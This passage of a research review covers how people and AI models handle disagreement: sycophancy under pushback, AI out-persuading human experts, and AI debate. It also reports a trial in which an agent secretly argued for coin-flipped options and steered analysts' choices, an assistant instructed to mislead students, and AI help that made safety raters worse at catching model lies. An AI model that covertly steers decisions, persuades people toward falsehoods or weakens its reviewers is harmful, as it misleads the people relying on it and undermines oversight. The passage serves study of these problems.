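The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, so they could not tell whether pushback also helps models fix wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured the effect of pushback on both right and wrong answers in small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, received the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a response and answered again. The challenge was the same in every case, so it gave the model no information about whether its answer was correct, and any improvement had to come from the model reconsidering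 the question.

How much room a response had for that second look made a large difference. Lee limited some responses to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, and others to 1,024 tokens.

| Model and question set | Length limit (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 59% |
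| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 77% |
| OLMo-2-7B, school science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 | 74% |

The last column follows from a simple rule. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers the model drops, and c the share of wrong answers it repairs. Pushback then changes accuracy by

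(1 − a)c − ak

The net gain is positive only if a is less than c/(c + k), the break-even accuracy. With long replies, Qwen3-4B repaired 147 of its 340 wrong answers and dropped 90 of its 660 right ones, a net gain of 57 in 1,000. Pushback can become harmful as a model improves, because if it gets more answers right at first but still repairs and drops them at the same rates, it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. OLMo's small loss could be due to chance, but its initial accuracy was above its break-even point.

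Other small models do much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that under pushback, a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned about 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, pushback would help them only if fewer than a quarter of their first answers were right. *Not One Belief* also found that empty challenges make models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. These studies differ in their models, their wording and the length of reply they allow, so longer replies may not always be enough.

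In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that pushback can trigger two very different behaviors in the most capable models. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 controlled replays. Each replay had a matching version without the user's objection, since models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again. On hard arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pressure.

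On those problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. Without pushback, it wrote out new working in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six polite objections, it did so in 70% to 91%, and at least 84% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. Haiku often changed its answer without any written working, and when a user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A test that counted only changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from the cases where Haiku simply gave in.

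The wording of the objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user was fairly confident of the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. For Haiku, the mild question had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the confident objection. A developer who tests only one kind of objection can therefore miss a weakness to another. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that casual, assertive rebuttals persuaded models most often, which is worrying because confidence is easy to express.

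### Training a model to tell good corrections from bad ones

Telling a model to stand firm may not help. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and this had no measurable effect. Lee also tried altering the model's internal activity to make it keep its answers. At one setting, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

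Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, trained for both abilities at once. They first measured how a model responded to three messages in a row supporting a different answer through evidence, logic, authority, emotion or plain repetition. The messages supported a wrong answer if the model had started out right, and the right answer if it had started out wrong.

On difficult professional questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 27% after three misleading messages. It accepted good corrections for 85% of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B adopted almost anything the user told it, accepting 99% of good corrections but also giving up 97% of its right answers.

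The researchers then trained Llama on pairs of replies with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely. The preferred reply refuted the user's claim when it was false and accepted it when it was true. This resembles the approval training that produces sycophancy, except that the preferred reply depends on whether the claim is true, not on what pleases the rater. On questions about safety, the model's accuracy under misleading pressure rose from 4% to 77%. Tan and colleagues report that the model also became more receptive to good corrections, and that neither prompting nor training only to resist produced both improvements.

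Their test gives a model only bad corrections when its first answer is right and only good ones when it is wrong. A model could therefore do well without weighing the arguments, by keeping the answers it has high confidence in and accepting corrections to the rest. In a hospital, a doctor may also replace a model's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. A harder test would include such corrections, along with good arguments for wrong answers and poor arguments for right ones.

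### When the machine argues too well

A model that resists bad corrections can still do harm by persuading people when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

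Much of the AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

These experiments measured how far people changed their views, but not whether they moved closer to the truth. Suppose a machine argues for one of two equally likely answers, and it convinces people 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Someone it convinces can be 75% sure that it is right. If a more skillful machine convinces people 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, someone it convinces can be only 51% sure that it is right. Being persuaded by a claim is evidence that it is true only to the extent that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, and a machine's skill at arguing can shrink that difference.

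Developers can also train models directly to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model better at persuading another model. It also became better at persuading models it had not practiced on.

People may make this worse by not arguing back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to talk people out of their initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, which makes arguing with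 it seem pointless. If so, a model may help by mentioning what evidence would change its answer.

A model can also disagree politely without giving way. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that reached the same conclusions but differed in how receptive they sounded to the other person's view. Participants preferred the more receptive replies and expected users to be more likely to listen to them. But those replies were also more likely to count as socially sycophantic under existing classifications. Training a model against that measure may therefore make it ruder without making it more honest.

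### One advocate, two advocates or a discussion

A chatbot that defends its own answer presents only one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge better when they hear both sides. The experiments involved 507 people and covered 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, before and after hearing the AI's arguments. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

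In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. In the single-advocate condition, one copy argued for a statement the researchers assigned, and the person could ask it questions. Other participants discussed a debate afterwards, either with other people or with two AI models. The researchers also worked out what groups would have decided by voting.

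| Arrangement | Right before | Right after hearing the AI | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

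People's judgments improved when they heard a debate but not when they heard a single advocate. Voting gave the best results, and discussion after the debate added little or nothing. A hospital with several doctors available might therefore have each one hear both sides and record a judgment before they confer.

The comparison between one advocate and two is imperfect because people in the debate condition began ten points lower, below chance, so they had more room to improve and some of their gain might have happened anyway. The result does suggest that people can't reliably recognize a bad case when they hear only one side. It doesn't show that advice from a good diagnostic model is useless, because such a model is usually right, whereas the single advocate argued for the false statement about half the time.

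People were more often right when they were confident after a debate. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of post-debate judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were 28% of the total. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

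A free conversation can work too, if the two sides are unsure about different things. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) paired 30 medical students with GPT-4 Turbo. Both answered questions about children's medicine, discussed some of them in an open chat, and answered again. Discussion made both the stronger and weaker partners more accurate, and together they did better than the stronger one had alone. Pairs of AI models did not beat their stronger member. When Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro talked in pairs, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, but the stronger one's fell from 80% to 78%.

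Sheffer and colleagues explain the difference with a measure that they compute before any discussion. Suppose a student gets 54 of the 60 questions she is sure about right and 20 of the 40 she is unsure about, for a total of 74. The model gets 44 of the first group right and 28 of the second, for a total of 72. If the student kept the answers she was sure of and took the model's answers to the rest, she would score 54 + 28 = 82, a possible gain of 8 points over her score alone. For the AI pairs, the possible gain was zero because the weaker model was not more accurate than the stronger one at any level of the stronger one's confidence.

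The experiments with students and with AI pairs used different questions, languages and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having a person in the conversation. The students also chose to discuss only 36% of the questions, and they may have gained partly because they picked ones where they needed help.

### Disputing only what the decision depends on

An advocate wastes the doctor's time if it contests every point, and gives her more than she can check if it sends ten arguments at once. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes that a person and an assistant dispute only "load-bearing" premises, those whose truth determines what to do.

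In Jain's example, a physics teacher uses an AI assistant to set exercises on Newton's third law. A student scores 85%, above the teacher's target of 80%, so the teacher prepares to move him on. But the student can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The teacher is assuming that a good score on exercises shows understanding. The assistant should point out that assumption and suggest a test that could settle it, such as having the student teach the idea back and try one new problem.

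The assistant's software would keep a record of premises outside the language model and mark each one as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence meets a standard set by the expert. The system may present an action as justified only if every premise that the justification depends on is committed, unless the expert overrides this rule and the system logs the risk. The rule is meant to prevent an unexamined assumption from passing as fact because it appears in a fluent explanation.

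What to do next depends on the kind of premise in dispute. If the two sides disagree about a goal, they reconsider it. If they disagree about what causes what, they look for evidence. If they disagree about how much evidence is enough, they negotiate a standard. As with clarifying questions, the assistant should raise a dispute only if settling it could change the action and is worth the interruption.

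The proposal is untested. Jain predicts that it would let experts reach equally good decisions sooner, judge better when to accept or override the assistant, and avoid reopening settled questions. Keeping the record could take more time than it saves, especially in an emergency. The software can trace only the premises that someone has entered. If nobody records the patient's swollen calf, the diagnosis could be wrong even when every listed premise is committed.

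### A correction tested and accepted

In the earlier emergency department example, the flight and the swollen calf alone make a clot three times as likely as pneumonia, and the shadow behind the heart lowers the probability of a clot to 60%. Suppose the hospital starts a blood thinner before the scan only if that probability is at least 70%.

The model tells the doctor that its estimate is 60%, and that the shadow is the main reason it isn't higher. "That shadow isn't pneumonia," she says. The model asks, "What makes you think so? If the shadow is old, I shouldn't be counting it." A sycophantic model would have apologized and agreed, and a stubborn one would have repeated that the shadow looks like an infection.

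She explains that the patient remembers a doctor telling him about a scar on his lung. An old scar, unlike a new infection, should appear on earlier images, so the model can test her correction. It finds the same shadow, at the same size, on an X-ray from two years ago. "You're right," it replies. "The shadow was already there, so it isn't evidence of pneumonia today. I now put the probability of a clot at 75%." That is above the hospital's threshold, so she orders the blood thinner.

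"So we can forget about pneumonia," she adds. Here the model should disagree and reply, "I'd still put it at 25%. Losing a reason to suspect pneumonia doesn't give us a reason to rule it out."

If the old X-ray had been clear, the model should have shown it to her and kept its estimate at 60%. If there had been no old X-ray, the patient's memory would still have been some evidence, so the estimate should have ended up between 60% and 75%.

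## Why people do not challenge the machine, and what helps

The doctor objected to the model's reading of the shadow because she remembered what the patient had said about a scar. On a busier night she might have accepted the diagnosis and moved on. She might not yet have formed her own view, or might not have noticed that the model had settled a question she would have answered differently.

### Giving way to a wrong answer

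In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the very experienced ones were right 46% of the time and the inexperienced ones only 20%.

Experience helped there, but it isn't reliable protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without detection software. The six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. This may be because they were the most likely to find those cancers unaided, but six people are too few to be sure.

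The researchers could tell when a reader had wrongly deferred to the AI because both experiments used cases with known correct answers. Professionals also use AI for many decisions that can't be checked this way.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The post summarizes a randomized trial that tested this assumption, described by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment, spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to roll out or discontinue an advisory service for members.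 The board would keep the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity.

The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | How enrolled farms changed over time relative to the others, or how the two groups' levels differ after statistical adjustment |
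| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

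A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, on 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained unprompted why a competent colleague might choose the other option. When an analyst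 had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed.

The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent had already shaped the recommendation through the four earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the agent's leanings on those choices alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

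Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were partly right, since the agent's direct influence on that last decision was weak. But they seem to have missed how much the earlier choices had already determined the recommendation. When asked to justify those choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

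The gap between 77% and 15% suggests self-deception but doesn't prove it. An analyst may know a standard argument for difference-in-differences (the first method in the table) without having learned it from the agent, and people who have to justify a choice normally give reasons for it rather than describe how they reached it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes more modestly that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, since no participant guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

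### Measuring deference when no answer is wrong

Automation bias can't describe what happened to these analysts, because neither option was wrong. Even an analyst who accepted all of the agent's preferences would have made no errors. The reliance patterns from the clinical studies don't apply either, because they require each judgment to be scored as correct or incorrect.

The alternative is to ask whether the decision would have come out differently if the machine had favored the other option. Nobody can observe that for a single decision, but a coin flip makes it possible to estimate for a group:

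Flip rate = P(person chooses A, given that the agent favors A) − P(person chooses A, given that the agent favors B)

A flip rate of 0 means that the agent's preference made no difference, and a rate of 1 means that it determined every choice. In the trial, the rate was 0.72. If no analyst chose an option because the agent preferred the other one, then 72 of every 100 choices depended on the coin. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and the agent happened to favor the analyst's choice in half of them. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives the 86% who "followed" the agent, so the headline figure slightly overstates the agent's influence.

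The flip rate does not distinguish analysts who think hard about a good argument and accept it from those who click through without thinking, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened. A follow-up study could separate the two by having the agent argue both options equally well and randomizing only which one it endorses. The arguments could not then explain why anyone still followed the endorsement.

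Deferring on a choice between two acceptable options is often harmless in a single analysis. But the choice of what to measure depends on what the board cares about, so it was not for the agent or the coin to decide. Deferring does more harm when many teams do it. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Ten teams that used it this way would probably make nearly the same choices, and a reader who saw ten matching results would take them for ten independent confirmations.

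### How far the trial reaches

The instructions made the agent an advocate, which an ordinary assistant is not, or not as consistently. The analysts worked on only one task, with synthetic data. They knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the stakes were low and the subject fairly neutral, and suspects that people are easier to sway on tasks that matter less to them. If so, a doctor treating her own patient might be harder to sway.

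Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it's a better reason for caution about the weaker results, such as the 17-point effect on the final recommendation.

The trial also does not show that the analysts would have done better alone. In IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, only 11 people worked without the agent, so 55% means six of them, and by 新智元's account they had chosen to work that way. Even so, the agent plausibly saved time and prevented mistakes, and people in an office will soon abandon a remedy that loses those benefits. The same report says that experience, education,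 self-rated skill and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far people followed the agent. Choosing better analysts is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people just need time to learn how good a machine is. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, which was about a question the student felt unsure about, the assistant always disagreed with the student.

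Students adopted the assistant's answer in 95% of these last conversations when it had always been right, and in 80% when its record was mixed. When it had been wrong all four times, they still adopted its answer in 61%, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. On a two-option question, a student who fully expected the assistant to be wrong again would have picked the opposite answer.

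The students had noticed the errors, rating the worst assistant 5.6 on a seven-point scale for how often it said wrong things. That assistant had been instructed to mislead them, but they could not tell whether it was doing so or making mistakes. The conversations also made students feel they knew more than they did. Across all three groups, confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

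Those results came with immediate feedback, and Jones and colleagues found that without it people didn't learn at all. In their summary figures, people who received feedback accepted advice from helpful assistants 67% of the time and from unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The 21% is well below the first experiment's 61%, probably because the later experiments with feedback ended on questions people felt sure about. A doctor whose hospital never tells her which diagnoses turned out wrong is in a similar position to the people without feedback, however long she has used the model.

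The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers. People accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human's 65%, and a good record raised trust in the AI more than in a person. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the result does not show that a doctor would trust a model over a senior colleague.

These rates are near the upper end of what to expect, because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as it could, allowed it to make things up, and chose questions on which people did no better than chance. The role of feedback, however, carries over to ordinary use. Feedback also gets in people's way less than the other remedies, since they don't have to do anything extra when they decide, but someone has to find out the true answer and report it.

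### Judging first

The most common advice is to record your own judgment before you see the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who first recorded provisional findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful. They took no longer to complete the task.

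This fits the knee MRI study, in which the radiologists had also committed to a diagnosis first. When the machine disagreed, they usually kept their diagnosis, and the diagnoses they kept were wrong more often than right.

Recording an answer first also does not protect someone who has little confidence in it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students wrote down an answer and a confidence rating before they talked to the assistant. On the questions they were unsure about, 79% still changed to the assistant's answer. Answering first seems to preserve whatever conviction a person already has, right or wrong. Its clearer benefit is that it leaves a record, which people need in order to tell whether the machine changed the decision.

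In open-ended work, unlike in reading an X-ray, people may not know what choices they are making, so they can't write down their view on them. If an agent computes yield per hectare and shows the result, the analyst may never consider another measure. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore suggest that agents flag such choices as they come up and ask for the user's view before giving their own. The idea is reasonable but unproven, because their trial had no group that worked with such an agent.

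### Having to pause or justify

Designers can also force people to think, using measures that researchers call cognitive forcing. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three such designs with 199 people. One made people wait for the AI's suggestion, another showed it only on request, and the third required people to make their own decision first. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

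That dislike is a practical problem because people find ways around procedures they resent. Forced reflection also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a questionnaire. Jones and colleagues found that people with this trait were more likely to resist persuasion, so forced reflection does less for people who are more easily persuaded and need it more.

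When people have to justify a choice in writing after receiving advice, the justification is poor evidence of independent thought. The analysts justified their choices, but most of them repeated the agent's reasons. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and cited the neighborhood or the property's features. Asking for the best argument against the chosen option would probably be more informative, particularly if the machine hasn't already given one.

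*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers and sorts the uses of language models in decisions into 17 roles. It includes cognitive forcing as one design choice among several. It also criticizes researchers for often proposing new roles for AI, including ones meant to support critical thinking, without comparing them with the alternatives.

### Why explanations can backfire

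Explanations have a mixed record of helping people judge a model's advice, even though a doctor who is told why the model suspects pneumonia should be able to spot a bad reason. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites some experiments in which explanations helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but many in which they had little effect on accuracy or made people follow wrong recommendations more often.

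An explanation of an answer is also an argument for it. Jones and colleagues found that talking with an assistant changed students' answers far more than being told only the assistant's chosen option. The conversation gave students more reasons to agree, and few of them could check those reasons.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI, varying the difficulty of both the mazes and the explanations. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. By that standard, the X-ray from two years ago with the same shadow is a good explanation, because the doctor can compare the images in seconds. A paragraph about the typical appearance of pneumonia is a poor one, because it takes time to read and she still has to trust the model's reading of the new X-ray.

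### Evidence for and against

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that machines stop recommending answers. In his "evaluative AI", the person suggests hypotheses and the machine gives evidence for and against each one. The doctor would ask about a clot and learn that the flight supports that diagnosis but the shadow doesn't. The machine would not give a 70% figure for the doctor to accept or reject.

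Reicherts and colleagues describe two comparisons of ways an AI system can support a decision. One, on a simple text classification task, found that recommendations, balanced evidence and arguments against the person's preferred answer each had advantages and drawbacks. The other compared recommending a diversion airport to airline pilots with giving them continuous support, such as highlighting constraints at nearby airports. The pilots accepted the continuous support more readily than the recommendation and relied less on bad advice. They decided fastest when they had both, so withholding the recommendation may slow pilots down when time is short.

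The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues tentatively support this, since people judged better after two AIs argued opposite sides but not after a single AI argued one side. A three-round debate is a lot of reading for a routine decision, so it makes most sense for the few choices that determine the outcome of a case.

### Help with one's own reasoning

Another design leaves the person's argument in place and has the machine comment on it. Reicherts and colleagues built two assistants for a simulated investment platform. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy. ExtendAI first asked users to write down what they planned to change in their portfolio and why, then returned the text with its remarks inserted in bold. For instance, if a user wrote that adding a technology fund would spread the risk, ExtendAI could point out that the portfolio already held many of the same companies.

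Twenty-one people used both assistants to choose investments from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old. ExtendAI fitted better with their own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. RecommendAI took less mental effort and gave them more ideas they hadn't considered. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

With 21 people, "slightly better" is weak evidence. The finding about new ideas matters more for a joint decision, because comments on a person's reasoning may leave out what that person never thought of. A doctor who writes "clot, because of the flight and the calf" will get useful comments about clots, but she also needs someone to mention the shadow. Writing the rationale also takes time. In a trial run, ten people with some investing experience took a median of eight minutes to build and explain a portfolio. That is acceptable for a pension decision but too long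 for most patients in an emergency department.

### Helping people who check AI outputs

Developers depend on human raters to judge AI outputs, both to train the systems and to catch harmful behavior. As outputs grow longer and harder to follow, developers may be tempted to give raters an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

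Unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Their mistakes differed enough that always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%. The raters also complemented Sonnet better than Google's Gemini did, because Gemini's errors overlapped more with Sonnet's.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. One showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. The other had Gemini split the task into parts, fill in the ones it was confident about, and leave the rest to the rater.

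| | Unaided | With three answers from Sonnet | Unaided | With subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Raters' accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, and with Gemini's help it rose, but the raters became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what they are needed for. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unaided raters got about 500 of those right, while raters who saw Sonnet's three answers got about 280 right. They made up for most of the loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right, but this adds nothing to what Sonnet could do alone. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and to 84.9% with the other.

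The three-answer list was meant to prevent this by showing alternatives. But when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list rarely picked the right one. On a set of questions about lying models, they did so only 11% of the time. The rationales may be part of the reason, because each supported its own answer and none gave reasons against the others. The Gemini method was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about different cultures Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, and raters mostly reviewed its work.

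Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without running a randomized experiment, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. The assistants also had no web search, unlike the models they were compared with on the two factual sets, which helps explain why accuracy on one of those sets fell by 26 points with Sonnet's help. But both methods raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points. A developer can only find out whether help will raise or lower accuracy by testing it, and has to look at the model's errors separately.

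### What would count as a meaningful check

Organizations treat a person's signature on a machine's output as evidence that the person judged it independently. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the person is to sign a correct output than a wrong one.

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases. One reviewer approves all 90 right outputs and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 98 outputs this reviewer approves, 92% are right, hardly better than the 90% without any review. A second reviewer approves 85 of the right outputs and only 2 of the wrong ones, so 98% of the approved outputs are right. An audit that counted only correct verdicts would rate the two reviewers about equal, with 92 and 93, although the first stops two errors and the second stops eight.

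A hospital or developer can tell them apart by slipping cases with known answers into the normal flow and counting how many of the machine's errors the reviewer stops and how many of its right answers the reviewer rejects. It also needs the same counts for people working unaided, or it will miss losses like those of the raters in Shi's study. If the review stops no more errors than it would by rejecting outputs at random, it is not a check. The reviewer also needs enough time to examine the outputs and the power to reject them, and approval fatigue can make even a good reviewer less effective.

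Judgment calls have no errors to plant, but a practical substitute is Turner's rule of signing an analysis only when able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An agent makes the second part easy. The four choices in the farming study, with two options each, give 16 versions of the analysis, and the agent can run them all. If 15 of the 16 put the gain above the board's threshold, it matters little who picked the options. If only eight do, the analyst should take the choice of measure back to the board, because only the board can say what it meant by productivity.

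## How people and software agents share a long task

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running programs, editing files, sending messages or buying things. The analysts in the farming study worked alongside their agent for about an hour and ended up with a report they could still correct. Other agents work for hours while the user does something else. They take hundreds of actions, a few of which can't be undone.

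*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Suppose this user is a hospital's finance officer, who also wants the agent to merge duplicate entries in the supplier list and pay any overdue invoices.

### Agreeing on a plan

The agent proposes to collect the invoices, match them with payments, merge duplicate supplier records, pay what is overdue and email the auditor. The officer knows that two suppliers with nearly identical names are different companies, so she edits the plan to keep them separate.

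In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the agent writes its plan as steps in ordinary language (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The user can edit the steps directly or by sending a message, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. In a study with 12 people, participants often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences, but some found that the agent didn't take their changes into account.

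A plan made before anyone has looked at the data may also be wrong. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets scientific researchers alternate between planning and carrying out the plan. A researcher can assign each step to the agent or to herself, run one step, correct the result, then revise the remaining steps. In a lab study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave users more control over the agent than a chat interface did and was about as easy to use.

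Agents can produce better work with a person than alone. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that worked with a person to agents that worked alone. Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's work 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews, though they may have favored work they had helped to shape. In simulations, the collaborative agents failed more often to finish within the step limit.

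Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent Magentic-UI on 162 research questions. The agent alone answered 30% correctly. With a language model playing a user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 52% correctly, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. However, the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so not all of the gain came from better guidance.

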